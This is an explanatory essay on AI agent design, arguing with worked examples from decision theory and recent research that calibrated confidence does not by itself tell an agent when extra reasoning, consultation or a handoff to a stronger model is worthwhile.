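# Why calibrated confidence does not tell an agent when to act further

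## Confidence, calibration and the decision to act further

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task over many steps. At each step the model reads the history so far, chooses an action such as running a command, opening a web page or editing a file, and receives the result. This repeats until the agent finishes or gives up. Agents fail often enough that developers give them ways to spend more effort on a difficult step. An agent can reason for longer before acting, compare several candidate actions, check a fact with a tool, retry the step, or hand the work to a stronger and more expensive model. All of this takes time and money and occasionally ruins a run that was going well, so a developer needs a rule for when to do it.

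Calibrated confidence is not enough to decide when an agent should take an extra step. The obvious rule is to step in when the agent reports a 30% chance of success and leave it alone when it reports 90%. If the agent is calibrated, these figures are accurate, so it succeeds about 30% of the time when it reports 30%. But they only forecast how the agent will do if it carries on as it is, while the case for an extra step depends on how much better the agent would do with it. At the same confidence level, an extra step can help a lot, make no difference or make things worse.

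### Base policy, intervention and gate

The agent's *base policy* is what it does without any extra step. An *intervention* is an extra step, such as more reasoning, sampled alternatives, a tool call, a retry or a handoff. A *gate* is the rule for deciding whether to trigger the intervention, based on the agent's current state (the task, the history and the condition of whatever the agent is working on). *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) writes the gate as a function that returns 1 or 0 for each state. The paper's interventions include rollouts, in which the system plays candidate actions forward, evaluates the results and keeps the best action.

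Commercial products already contain gates. Anthropic's documentation for *adaptive thinking*, a feature of its Claude models, describes a gate on reasoning. For each request, the model assesses how complex the problem is and whether thinking longer would improve its reply. It may answer a simple factual question immediately and think at length about a difficult bug. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy*, a post from April 2026, describes a gate on consultation. A cheaper model does the work and asks a stronger one for guidance when it "hits a decision it can't reasonably solve".

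The consultation rule is worded in terms of need, or whether the agent would do badly on its own. The reasoning rule is worded in terms of benefit, or whether extra effort would improve the result. People often treat the two as interchangeable because they often go together. But when a decision is too hard for both the cheap model and the expensive one, the agent needs help and would not benefit from the help available.

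### What calibration measures

A *confidence score* is a number meant to express how likely an agent's action or answer is to be right. The score is calibrated if, among all the cases given probability p, a fraction p turn out right. Suppose three forecasters each assign a probability of success to every one of 100 tasks, and an agent then attempts the tasks and succeeds on 46.

| Tasks | Successes | Sharp forecaster | Constant forecaster | Inflated forecaster |
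|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 hard | 10 (20%) | 20% | 46% | 60% |
| 30 middling | 18 (60%) | 60% | 46% | 80% |
| 20 easy | 18 (90%) | 90% | 46% | 95% |
| **Expected calibration error** | | 0 | 0 | 27 points |
| **AUROC** | | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

*Expected calibration error* is the average gap between stated and actual success. To compute it, sort the cases by stated probability, take the gap between the stated figure and the actual success rate in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size. The inflated forecaster is out by 40, 20 and 5 points on the hard, middling and easy tasks, which averages to 27. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) gives the formal version:

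ECE = E | E[y | p(x)] − p(x) |

Here p(x) is the forecast for case x, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

Real agents can be more miscalibrated than the inflated forecaster. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports agents that predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded on 22% of tasks. Training can close much of such a gap. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) cut the calibration error of a small agent from 0.42 to below 0.12. These figures call for some caution because, in practice, researchers have to group nearby probabilities into bins to compare them with success rates. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the number and width of the bins can change which of two methods scores better.

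The constant forecaster in the table has no calibration error because it gives every task the overall success rate, and the agent succeeds at that rate. But its forecasts don't help decide which tasks deserve attention. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) repeats an old example from weather forecasting, in which a forecaster announces a 50% chance of rain every day in a place where it rains on half the days. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated but don't help distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

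The constant forecaster cannot rank tasks. The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the chance that a score places a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. Guessing scores 0.5, and so does the constant forecaster. The inflated forecaster ranks the tasks in the same order as the sharp one, so both score 0.80. A developer could build the same gate on either, because a threshold of 50% on the sharp forecasts picks out the same 50 hard tasks as a threshold of 70% on the inflated ones. If the forecasts are calibrated, the developer can also read the threshold as a real probability.

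When an agent works in steps, its confidence may refer to the current step or to the whole task, and calibrated confidence in each step does not guarantee calibrated confidence in the task. Lin and colleagues show this with a two-step agent whose steps both depend on one toss of a fair coin. Each step succeeds half the time, so 50% confidence at each step is perfectly calibrated, and multiplying the two gives 25% for the task. But the true chance of finishing the task is 50% if both steps succeed on heads, and zero if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails. Hathidara avoids the problem by defining confidence at every step as the probability that the whole attempt will eventually succeed. The rest of the argument uses this definition because it is the most favourable to confidence as a guide to action.

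### What the extra step is worth

The quantity that should drive a gate is the *counterfactual utility* of the intervention, or its benefit for short. At a state s it is

U(s) = E[outcome with the intervention] − E[outcome without it] − cost

where E stands for the average over many runs from that same state. The gate should fire when U(s) is above zero. Li and colleagues use this definition without the cost term. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, use it with the costs folded into the outcomes.

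The penalty for acting further has to be in the same units as the outcome, and choosing its size is a practical judgement. In one live test, Zhang and colleagues scored a success as 1 and a failure as −1, then subtracted 0.05 for a handoff to a stronger model and 0.01 for every step. Turning a failure into a success adds 2 to the score, so, leaving the step penalties aside, a handoff makes up for its penalty once it raises the chance of success by 2.5 percentage points.

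When the outcome is either success or failure, calibrated confidence estimates one term of this formula, the expected outcome without the intervention, but not the expected outcome with it. A *failure score*, which estimates the probability that the agent fails if it continues without intervention, has the same limitation. Confidence does limit the possible benefit. An agent with a 95% chance of success can gain at most 5 points, so an intervention is a waste if a 5-point gain would not justify it. At 40%, an intervention could raise the chance of success by up to 60 points or lower it by up to 40, so confidence gives little guidance on whether to intervene.

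An agent has 40% confidence in each of two states, A and B, and the figure is exactly right in both. Calibration alone doesn't guarantee this, because a calibrated 40% could be the average of some states at 10% and others at 70%. In both A and B, the agent then does further work before it acts.

| State | Success without further work | Success with further work | Benefit, before cost |
|---|---|---|---|
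| A | 40% | 70% | +30 points |
| B | 40% | 25% | −15 points |

Suppose the agent meets A and B equally often. A gate that fires whenever confidence is below 50% fires in both, gaining 30 points of success in A and losing 15 in B, for an average gain of 7.5 points. A gate that fires only in A gains an average of 15. A developer who compared the confidence gate only with having no gate would probably be pleased with it, but would miss half of the available gain.

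The result depends on the mixture of states. If B makes up three quarters of them, the gate that fires below 50% gains a quarter of 30 points and loses three quarters of 15, for a net loss of 3.75 points. The agent would do better with no gate, even though its confidence and calibration have not changed. Moving the threshold does not help, because the agent's confidence is the same in A and B and any threshold treats them alike. Deducting points for the extra work widens the gap between this gate and one that fires only in A. With equal shares of A and B and a deduction of 5 points each time a gate fires, the confidence gate nets 2.5 points and the gate that fires only in A nets 12.5.

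Li and colleagues argue that more work can make a language-model agent less likely to succeed, as in State B, because the same model both proposes the actions and judges them. The classical theory of when to think further assumes this cannot happen, since a thinker can always ignore the result and do what it would have done anyway. But if the agent has not found the evidence it needs, or has misread what it found, its rollouts start from the same missing or mistaken information, and the action it then chooses can be worse than the original one. State A is more like a programming task with several workable designs, where trying them out separates the good from the bad.

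Equal risk can also call for different responses for simpler reasons. Zhang and colleagues describe two states with the same failure score of 0.82. A handoff can rescue one, but the other will fail whoever takes over, so it is best to stop there and avoid using more resources. Lin and colleagues point to how easily an agent can undo a mistake. Opening the wrong file is easy to reverse, but sending an email to the wrong person may not be.

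Prompting a model to consult a stronger one more often has improved results on some tasks and worsened them on others. The documentation for Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, the product version of the consultation scheme, includes a prompt that pushes Haiku, a small and cheap model, to consult a stronger model more often, particularly before it first changes any file. Close variants of that prompt raised the pass rate by roughly 7.5 percentage points on an internal coding benchmark but lowered accuracy by about 4 points on a 1,266-case benchmark of reading and browsing. With Opus, a much stronger model, similar instructions added 7 to 10 points on tasks where it had been consulting too little, but had roughly no net effect on a mixed workload because Opus also began to consult on tasks that needed no planning.

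The timing of a consultation also matters. When Anthropic tried a reminder to consult at the second turn, performance was 3 to 4 points lower on workloads where the first consultation would otherwise have come at the seventh turn or later. One likely reason is that the working model has gathered little for the adviser to look at by the second turn, and an early consultation can replace a later, better one. All these figures are averages over whole workloads and compare prompts rather than single consultations, so they don't show in which states a consultation helped. They still make it hard to treat "consult when in doubt" as a safe default.

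Li and colleagues use the term *utility calibration* for what a gate needs, which is a score aligned with whether extra computation improves the final outcome. Ordinary confidence calibration aligns a score with whether the agent's action is correct. A confidence score is aligned with both only under special conditions, which need a proper proof. Outside those conditions, a developer has to estimate the benefit of the extra computation directly, which is awkward.

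### The missing outcome

Calculating U(s) requires the outcomes at a state both with and without the intervention. Logs of past runs contain only one of these, because the agent either received the intervention at that state or did not. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ordinary logs cannot identify the benefit without extra assumptions, which would themselves be open to doubt.

Comparing runs that received the intervention with runs that did not fails to measure its effect, because the gate decided which runs received it. For example, a gate that fires below 50% confidence might produce a log with states A and B in equal numbers, along with many easier states in which the agent is 80% confident and succeeds 80% of the time. In this log, runs with the intervention succeed 47.5% of the time and runs without it succeed 80% of the time. The intervention appears to lower the success rate by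 32.5 points when it actually raises it by 7.5. Restricting the comparison to states at 40% confidence is impossible because the gate fired in all of them, leaving no runs without the intervention.

Using a coin toss to decide when to do the extra work would correct the developer's estimate of the average gain. Among states at 40% confidence, the developer would find success rates of 47.5% with the extra work and 40% without it, a gain of 7.5 points. But the developer would still see only one outcome for each state, and couldn't separate A from B unless the log also recorded some feature on which they differ.

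Developers can obtain the missing outcome by *branching*, which means restoring a saved state and running each available choice from it, so that the results with and without the intervention share a starting point. Zhang and colleagues do this by replaying a run up to the chosen step, and Li and colleagues do it by copying the environment. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) describes copying a checkpoint, forcing one action for one turn, letting the original agent continue and grading the result.

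## When a calibrated score is enough to decide, and when it is not

Branching adds to the number of runs a developer has to pay for, and some environments cannot restore a saved state, so it helps to know when calibrated confidence is enough without branching. Decision theorists worked out much of the answer decades before language models existed, while studying how much a piece of information is worth to someone making a choice.

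### The value of checking

Suppose an agent has to answer a yes-or-no question and gives "yes" a 60% chance of being right. Before answering, it can run a test that is right 55% of the time, whether the true answer is yes or no. Another agent, with a different question, gives "yes" a 90% chance and has a test that is right 99% of the time. Both agents are perfectly calibrated. The table shows how often each combination of true answer and test result occurs.

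| Agent and test | True answer | Test returns "yes" | Test returns "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% confident, 55% test | Yes | 33% | 27% |
| | No | 18% | 22% |
| 90% confident, 99% test | Yes | 89.1% | 0.9% |
| | No | 0.1% | 9.9% |

The 90% agent has more reason to check than the 60% agent, even though it is more confident. The 60% agent gains nothing from its test. Even when the test returns "no", "yes" is still more likely, by 27 to 22, so the agent answers "yes" either way and is right 60% of the time. The 90% agent should switch to "no" when its test returns "no", because "no" is then right eleven times as often as "yes". By following the test, it is right in 89.1% + 9.9% = 99% of cases, a gain of 9 points.

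If an agent's confidence p is at least 50%, the gain from a test of this kind with accuracy q is q − p when q is larger than p, and zero otherwise. If every state came with the same test, lower confidence would never mean a smaller gain, so a threshold on confidence would be a good gate. Confidence misleads here because the two tests differ in accuracy and neither agent's confidence reflects that difference.

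*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces this way of valuing information to Howard's 1966 work. In 1968, Matheson applied it to a reasoner's choice of what to compute, which is close to the choice a gate has to make.

### Free evidence and the freedom to ignore it

The 60% agent wastes its time on the test but does not become less accurate. The statistician I. J. Good proved more generally in 1967 that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a choice for someone who uses it properly. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and its history. Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on many facts about the race to one based on the jockey alone. Frank Ramsey had already proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and Hosiasson had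 published a closely related argument in 1931.

The proof is short. Let P(Hᵢ) be the probability of hypothesis Hᵢ, uᵢⱼ the utility of act j if that hypothesis is true, and Eₖ the possible results of an observation. Someone who chooses without looking can expect

maxⱼ Σₖ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ

and someone who looks first can expect

Σₖ maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ

The two quantities differ only in where the maximum is taken. An agent that doesn't look must choose one act for all possible results, while an agent that looks first can choose the best act for each result. Because the agent that looks can still choose the same act every time, the second quantity cannot be smaller than the first. It is larger unless one act is best whatever the result, as is the case for the 60% agent.

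Good restricted the theorem to evidence that uses negligible resources to gather. Ahmed and Salow list its other conditions in *Don't Look Now*. The observation must not affect anything the acts' success depends on. The chooser must update by the rules of conditional probability and know beforehand that they will. An AI agent can easily break the first of these, for example by running a test suite that changes the database it is about to query.

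A more serious problem arises when the agent has to act on whatever the extra computation returns. Suppose the agent is 90% confident in "yes" and runs a test that is right 80% of the time. If it can weigh the result against what it already knew, it keeps its answer even after a "no", because "yes" is still ahead by 18 to 8, and its accuracy stays at 90%. If it has to answer as the test does, its accuracy falls to 80%. If p is the agent's accuracy without the test and q is the test's accuracy, a test the agent must follow is worth q − p, even when that is negative, while a test it can overrule is worth q − p or zero, whichever is larger.

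An agent that mistakes the 80% test for a 99% test loses the same 10 points as one obliged to follow the test, because it also switches on every "no". It expected to gain 9 points from the test. Good's theorem does not rule out this loss, because it concerns expected value under the agent's own probabilities.

Ahmed and Salow describe a stranger case in which looking guarantees a loss. A clock has one hand and 60 unmarked positions, and an observer can locate the hand only to within one position. One bet pays a dollar if the position is odd, another pays a dollar if it is even, and each costs 60 cents. Without looking, each bet is worth 50 cents, so a sensible person buys neither. If the hand is at 53, an observer who looks can narrow the position only to 52, 53 or 54. Two of the three are even, so the observer thinks "even" is 67% likely and buys the losing bet. The same happens at every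 position. Philosophers dispute whether a glance provides evidence of this form, and an observer who put most weight on the middle position would benefit from looking. Ahmed and Salow also credit Geanakoplos with showing in 1989 that the theorem can fail because of more ordinary faults, including forgetfulness, wishful thinking and taking a signal at face value.

Li and colleagues place many language-model agents in the position of the agent that has to follow its test. They write the classical value of computation as

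E[max(V(a_T), V(a_base))] − V(a_base)

where a_T is the action that the extra computation selects, a_base is the action the agent would otherwise have taken, and V is the value of each. The maximum represents the freedom to discard a bad result. Without that freedom the maximum drops out, leaving E[V(a_T)] − V(a_base), which can be negative. A developer could win back some of the protection by keeping the original action and having an independent check choose between the two, but only to the extent that the check can tell which is better.

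### Did the classical theory rule out negative value?

Li and colleagues are referring to *rational metareasoning*, the classical theory of how a reasoner with limited time should choose its computations. Their claim that this theory rules out negative value is wrong if taken literally, because its best-known developers, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, used negative value as the signal to stop.

Russell (2013), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, a conference paper originally from 1990, gives the rule for a program that plays the board game Othello. The program keeps performing the computation with the highest net value, meaning expected benefit minus cost, until no computation has positive net value, and then it moves. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, a summary of part of Russell and Wefald's 1991 book, records the same stopping rule and writes the value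 of a computation S as

V(S) = Δ(S) − TC(|S|)

Here Δ(S) is the benefit and TC(|S|) is the cost of the time that S takes. *Reflection and action under scarce resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 2022; first published in 1989) similarly defines the expected value of computation as the net change in value from spending computational resources. *Learning to select computations* (2017) also subtracts the cost, and assigns a value of zero to stopping.

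The claim holds up better for the benefit before cost, which is the quantity that Li and colleagues use. Suppose the program's best move so far has value α, and a computation will revise the value of a rival move to some x with probability density p(x). Russell gives the expected benefit as

E[Δ] = ∫ p(x)(x − α) dx, taken over x from α upwards

The integral starts at α because a rival that comes out below α leaves the choice unchanged. The integrand is never negative, and the integral is zero when no possible result would lift the rival above the current best move. Russell's program skips such computations as irrelevant, and the 60% agent's test is irrelevant in the same sense.

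However, this formula gives the benefit the program expects by its own estimates. In Liu's summary, the actual benefit is the utility of the move chosen after the computation minus the utility of the move chosen before it. This can be negative, since a program can think for longer and settle on a worse move. Li and colleagues make much the same comparison once they drop the maximum. The classical definition therefore allows computation to do harm, and the guarantee comes from assuming that the program's evaluations are sound and that it is free to keep its first choice.

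Where those assumptions are reasonable, the method can do very well. Russell's program won six of eight games against a standard search that looked six moves deep, while examining about 76,000 positions to its opponent's 4.6 million. Eight games is a small sample, but a sixtyfold reduction in positions examined is unlikely to be due to chance. The same assumptions are much less reliable for a language-model agent.

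### What a score has to preserve

A confidence score summarizes a state in one number. Zhang and colleagues give the exact condition under which such a summary keeps all the information the decision needs. They call a summary *sufficient* for control if a rule based only on the summary can select a best action in every state, except possibly states that occur with probability zero. When the choice is between continuing and intervening, a summary is sufficient if and only if the sign of the benefit can be determined from it. States where the benefit is exactly zero don't matter, because both choices are equally good there.

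If a summary reveals the sign of the benefit, a gate can fire whenever the sign is positive and always be right. Conversely, if a gate that reads only the summary is always right, the sign can be inferred from its decisions, and therefore from the summary. A single bit per state is enough, so the summary can leave out both the size of the benefit and the agent's chance of success. Yet even a perfectly accurate chance of success may not reveal the sign. States A and B both have a confidence of 40%, but their benefits have opposite signs.

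Most summaries will fall somewhat short of sufficiency, so a developer also needs to know how much a given one costs. Let Q_a(h) be the expected utility of action a in state h, and g(h) the summary of that state. Zhang and colleagues define the loss as

Gap(g) = E[max_a Q_a(h)] − E[max_a E[Q_a(h) | g(h)]]

The first term is the value of choosing with full knowledge of the state. The second is the value of the best rule that uses only the summary, and so must give the same action for every state that shares it. As in Good's proof, the two terms differ in where the maximum is taken, and for the same reason the gap is never negative. The gap is the value of learning the full state for someone who has seen only the score.

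The intervention raises the success rate by 30 points in State A and lowers it by 15 in State B. The table shows the loss for three mixtures of the two states, before any cost is included.

| Share of B | Gain with full knowledge | Best rule that reads confidence | Its gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 15 points | Always intervene | 7.5 points | 7.5 points |
| Two thirds | 10 points | Either | 0 | 10 points |
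| Three quarters | 7.5 points | Never intervene | 0 | 7.5 points |

The loss is 7.5 points both when B makes up half of the states and when it makes up three quarters, but for different reasons. When B makes up half, the best available rule is to intervene everywhere, which does harm in B. When B makes up three quarters, the best rule is never to intervene, which misses the gain in A. The loss peaks at 10 points, where the harm from always intervening equals the gain missed by never intervening, and confidence doesn't help choose between them. More data on how often the agent succeeds at 40% confidence would not reduce any of these losses, because the 40% is already exact.

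Zhang and colleagues also prove a lower bound that needs less information. Suppose one action beats every alternative by at least γ in some states, and a different action does so in others. At each value of the score, take the smaller of the shares of these two groups of states. The average loss is at least γ times the average of those smaller shares. For A and B, γ is 15 points. When their shares are equal, the bound is 7.5 points, equal to the exact loss. When B makes up three quarters, the bound is 3.75 points, half the exact loss.

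They tested the idea on 50,000 simulated states, some hard but recoverable and others hard and unrecoverable. They sorted the states into 200 narrow bins by their true probability of failure and chose the best single action for each bin. That action was wrong for 18.1% of states. They built the simulation to violate the sufficiency condition, so this figure doesn't measure how common the problem is among real agents. It does show that the problem remains even when the failure score has no error beyond the width of the bins.

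Li and colleagues state a broader result, that no gate using only an uncertainty signal can do at least as well as the base policy across different settings. As worded, this is too strong, because a gate that never fires matches the base policy everywhere. Their proof covers gates whose firing varies with the signal. For any such gate, they construct a setting, within their simplified model of helpful and harmful states, where the gate performs worse than the base policy. This is a good reason to check a gate before using it in a new setting, but it does not rule out a confidence gate that a developer has fitted to one setting and tested there.

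### Why recalibration does not separate the states

Recalibration is a natural fix for a score that leads to poor decisions. The usual methods apply an increasing function to the score, which might change a stated 80% to 60% but leaves the states ranked in the same order.

Let g(h) be the score and T a strictly increasing function. For any threshold t,

T(g(h)) > T(t) if and only if g(h) > t

For every threshold on the old score, there is therefore a threshold on the new score that makes the gate fire in the same states, and vice versa. Thresholds outside the range of the score give the gates that always or never fire. The same holds for several thresholds, provided that the actions stay in the same order along the score. If the developer is free to choose the threshold, the best gate after recalibration is exactly as good as the best gate before it. In one test, Zhang and colleagues cut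 a score's calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 and found that decisions based on it were no better.

The result does not cover a threshold fixed in advance. The inflated forecaster from the earlier example gives every task at least 60%, so a gate that fires below 50% would never fire. Recalibration lowers the hard tasks to 20%, so the gate would then fire on all 50 of them. The result also does not cover recalibration curves with flat stretches, which isotonic regression, a common method, can produce. A flat stretch gives one value to states that had different raw scores, so it can only discard information.

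Recalibrating separately for each kind of task can change the order of states and sharpen a forecast of success. It still would not separate A from B, because recalibration targets the agent's success rate without help, which is 40% in both.

### When confidence is enough

The simplest favourable case is an intervention that always succeeds at a known cost. If the agent's chance of success without it is p and the cost is c, the benefit of intervening is 1 − p − c, so the gate should trigger the intervention when p is below 1 − c. The failure score is then enough to decide, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Calibration is also useful here because it lets the developer calculate the right threshold without running the intervention.

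In the example with three forecasters and 50 hard, 30 middling and 20 easy tasks, suppose a handoff always succeeds but carries a penalty equal to 25 percentage points of success. The gate should then hand off any task whose predicted chance of success is below 75%.

| Forecaster | Tasks where the gate fires | Average gain per task, after cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp | Hard and middling | 32 points |
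| Constant | All | 29 points |
| Inflated | Hard only | 27.5 points |

The constant forecaster, which cannot rank tasks at all, beats the inflated one, which ranks them as well as the sharp one does. A developer who compared the constant and inflated forecasters by AUROC alone would wrongly pick the inflated one. It puts the middling tasks at 80%, just above the threshold, so the agent misses a handoff worth 15 points on each of them. Recalibration would raise the inflated forecaster's result from 27.5 points to 32.

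An intervention that succeeds at the same rate on every kind of task is almost as easy to handle. If a handoff succeeds 70% of the time and carries a 5-point penalty, the gate should trigger it when the score is below 65%. The developer needs a pilot to find the 70%, but only has to measure a single average.

Confidence can also be enough when the intervention's success rate varies, as long as the benefit falls steadily as confidence rises. Tasks that are hard for the agent are often harder for the helper too. Suppose the helper succeeds 58% of the time where the agent succeeds 20%, 74% where the agent succeeds 60%, and 86% where the agent succeeds 90%. The benefit falls from 38 percentage points to 14 and then to −4. If it changes linearly between these points, it reaches zero at a confidence of about 83%, and a threshold there gives the right decision in every state. The developer has to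 find this threshold by trying the intervention at several confidence levels. Once it is set, calibration adds little, because the inflated score would work just as well with its own threshold.

For a single fixed cost, the gate works if the benefit is above the cost at every confidence below some threshold and below the cost at every confidence above it. The benefit doesn't have to fall steadily as confidence rises. A steady fall, however, guarantees that such a threshold exists for every possible cost, which matters to a developer whose prices may change.

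### Cascades of models

Handoffs between models are where researchers have studied these conditions most closely. In a *cascade*, a cheap model answers first and a *deferral rule* decides whether to pass the input on to a more expensive one. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derive the best possible rule for models that sort inputs into categories. Let η₁(x) and η₂(x) be the chances that the cheap and the expensive model are right on input x, and c the cost of calling the expensive one. Keeping the cheap answer carries an expected loss of 1 − η₁(x), and deferring carries 1 − η₂(x) + c. Deferring is better exactly when

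η₂(x) − η₁(x) > c

This is the counterfactual utility again, with the handoff as the intervention. The term c can be a price or stand for a limit on the share of inputs the expensive model may handle. Each wrong decision loses utility equal to the difference between the two sides of the inequality, so errors on close calls do little harm.

A confidence rule uses only η₁. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that it matches the best rule at every deferral rate if η₁ and η₁ − η₂ rank all inputs in the same order, meaning that the benefit of deferring falls steadily as η₁ rises. This condition holds when the second model is equally accurate on every input. They also describe three situations in which a confidence rule can fail.

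A calibrated score is not enough when the expensive model is a specialist, excellent on some inputs and poor on the rest. With ten categories, for example, a specialist might be almost always right on half of the inputs and guess on the other half, where it scores 10%. Suppose the cheap model is right 60% of the time in the specialist's field and 40% outside it, and its confidence matches those rates, so it is perfectly calibrated. A gate that defers below 50% confidence sends the specialist only the inputs outside its field. Accuracy falls by 30 points on those inputs, or 15 points overall. Deferring the other half instead would raise overall accuracy by about 20 points.

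Label noise causes waste instead of harm. If some inputs have random labels, neither model can do better than chance on them. The cheap model's low confidence on these inputs is correct, so the gate forwards them to an expensive model that will do no better.

Distribution shift is a change in the relation between inputs and right answers after training. It can make a cascade perform badly even if the expensive model is an expert on every kind of input, because the cheap model's confidence no longer matches its accuracy. Recalibrating the cheap model would fix the decision about when to defer to the expensive one. Recalibration does not help when the expensive model is a specialist or the labels are noisy, because in those cases even calibrated confidence is a poor guide to when to defer.

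Applying the best rule directly would mean running the second, more compute-intensive model on every input to get its confidence, which a cascade is meant to avoid. Jitkrittum and colleagues instead train a small extra model on inputs that both models in the cascade have already answered. One version predicts the difference in correctness between the two, and another predicts the second model's confidence.

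It is less clear how much this improves on plain confidence in practice. Jitkrittum and colleagues remark that confidence-based deferral often works very well. Warren and Dras (2025), in *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence*, observe that the 2023 experiments on image recognition showed little improvement over it. Their own system did better, reducing the number of multiple-choice questions sent from a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 language model to the 70-billion-parameter version by up to 42.5%. A small proxy model predicts from the question alone how confident the larger Llama model would be, and a second small model combines that prediction with readings from the smaller Llama model's internal layers.

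That is a best case, and part of the improvement came from the internal readings, which helped even without the proxy. Warren and Dras also train their deferral model to recognise questions that the small model gets wrong and the large one gets right. This target ignores questions on which the large model would replace a right answer with a wrong one. A question with a 30% chance that deferring fixes a wrong answer and no chance that it spoils a right one counts the same under this target as a question with a 30% chance of each, although only the first is worth deferring.

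### Calibrating the outcome of each action

A defender of calibration can accept all of this and reply, with good reason, that developers have been calibrating the wrong thing. Confidence describes the outcome of only one action, continuing, which isn't enough to choose between two. Forecasts that are calibrated for the outcome of each available action do support good decisions.

Medical statisticians face the same task when they predict how much a treatment will help a particular patient. Their predictions are calibrated if, among patients with a predicted gain of 10 points, the average gain is 10. An agent's benefit score can be calibrated in the same way. Let û be the predicted net benefit of intervening, and suppose that E[U | û] = û. Among states with a given score, intervening gains that score on average, so the best rule based only on the score is to intervene whenever û is above zero.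 Its expected gain is E[max(û, 0)], which cannot be negative. Calibrated confidence does not guarantee a nonnegative expected gain, as the mixture with three quarters B showed.

*Decision calibration* is a related but less demanding idea. It requires forecasts to be right on average only about the results of the decisions people will base on them. For a gate, the average predicted outcomes with and without the intervention should be right both among the states where the gate fires and among those where it doesn't. A developer can check this with four averages. If they match the actual averages, and the gate fires when the predicted benefit is positive, the gate does at least as well as always intervening or never intervening, though some other rule might do better.

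A score can be calibrated for benefit without being informative. For example, a score that assigned every state the average benefit would be perfectly calibrated. With equal shares of A and B, it would predict 7.5 points everywhere, so a gate using it would always fire and gain 7.5 of the 15 points available. With three quarters B, it would predict −3.75, so the gate would never fire and would gain nothing. This avoids the harm that the confidence gate did in that mixture, but merging the two states still loses 7.5 points in both cases. The score can reduce that loss only by using a feature that differs between A and B.

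Calibrating the two forecasts separately is also not enough. Suppose a coding agent succeeds on 30% of long tasks without tests, 70% of short tasks with tests, and 50% of the two remaining kinds, and that all four kinds are equally common. Handing off a task does not change its chance of success. One model forecasts the agent's success from the length of the task, giving 40% for long tasks and 60% for short ones. Another forecasts the success of a handoff from the presence of tests, giving 40% without tests and 60% with them. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated. But for a long task with tests, the forecasts are 40% for the agent and 60% for the handoff, which implies a 20-point benefit that does not exist. To avoid this error, the developer has to calibrate the difference itself, or calibrate both forecasts among states that share the same pair of values.

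With more than two actions, the difference in value between two of them is not enough either. If the agent can also quit, as in the work of Zhang and colleagues, a handoff can be better than continuing but worse than quitting, so the gate needs the value of each action.

Checking a benefit score takes more work than checking confidence. A developer can use ordinary logs to check whether an agent that reported 40% confidence succeeded 40% of the time. To check a predicted benefit, the developer has to group states with similar predictions, randomly choose which of them receive the intervention, and compare the success rates. This requires only averages, not branching, but the averages are noisy. With success rates near 50%, estimating the difference to within about 5 points takes about 800 runs with the intervention and 800 without it in each group.

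## Choosing a signal: what confidence scores and difficulty estimators predict

Measuring benefit directly takes so many runs that most developers start with a signal they already have or can easily train. Researchers call these signals measures of "uncertainty" or "difficulty", but those labels are little help in judging whether a signal can guide a gate. To judge that, it helps to know which outcome the developer fits the signal to and whether the intervention played any part in producing that outcome.

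| Signal | What it estimates | What developers fit it to | Does the intervention enter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | How spread out the model's next-token probabilities are | Nothing | No |
| Agreement among samples | How often the model proposes the same action | Nothing | No |
| Stated confidence | The chance of success, as the model reports it | Nothing | No |
| Trained confidence | The chance that the current attempt succeeds | Final success of the agent on its own | No |
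| Difficulty probe | The chance of success on a problem | Success in one fixed setting | Only if probes cover several settings |
| Think-or-not policy | Nothing, since it makes the choice itself | Reward, often minus cost | Yes |
| Gain predictor | The improvement from more computation | Results with different amounts of computation | Yes |

### Signals that need no training

A language model writes in small units called tokens, and at each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. *Token entropy* measures how spread out those probabilities are. It is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as more tokens become plausible. Entropy can be high because two different actions are both likely, or only because the model could word the same action in several ways.

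Further training can make entropy misleading. Hathidara compared it with stated confidence in a 7-billion-parameter agent that did household tasks, text adventures and simulated online shopping. Before training, low entropy predicted success better than stated confidence did in all three. After Hathidara trained the agent to report better confidence, its average entropy fell about sixfold, and in the shopping tasks low entropy predicted success with an AUROC of 0.43, worse than guessing. A developer who gates on entropy should recheck whether it predicts success whenever the model changes.

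Agreement among samples is measured from the model's behaviour instead of its probabilities. Sethi (2026), in *Don't Overthink It*, built a gate that draws two actions and acts if they match. If they differ, it keeps sampling until three quarters of the samples agree or it reaches a cap, and then takes the most common action. On 50 school maths problems with a cap of four, the gate averaged 2.68 calls and matched the 82% accuracy of always drawing four. That average implies the first two answers differed on about a third of the problems.

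The same gate did not improve success on 30 household navigation tasks. High agreement went with success there too, but every method succeeded 36.7% of the time, whether it drew one action per step or eight. Sethi emphasises that the gate used 39% fewer calls than always drawing four, but it used about two and a half times as many as drawing one. The 3-billion-parameter model probably could not plan these tasks however often it voted. Agreement does put some limit on the benefit of more votes, because another vote is unlikely to change a unanimous choice, but it can't show whether changing a divided choice would be an improvement.

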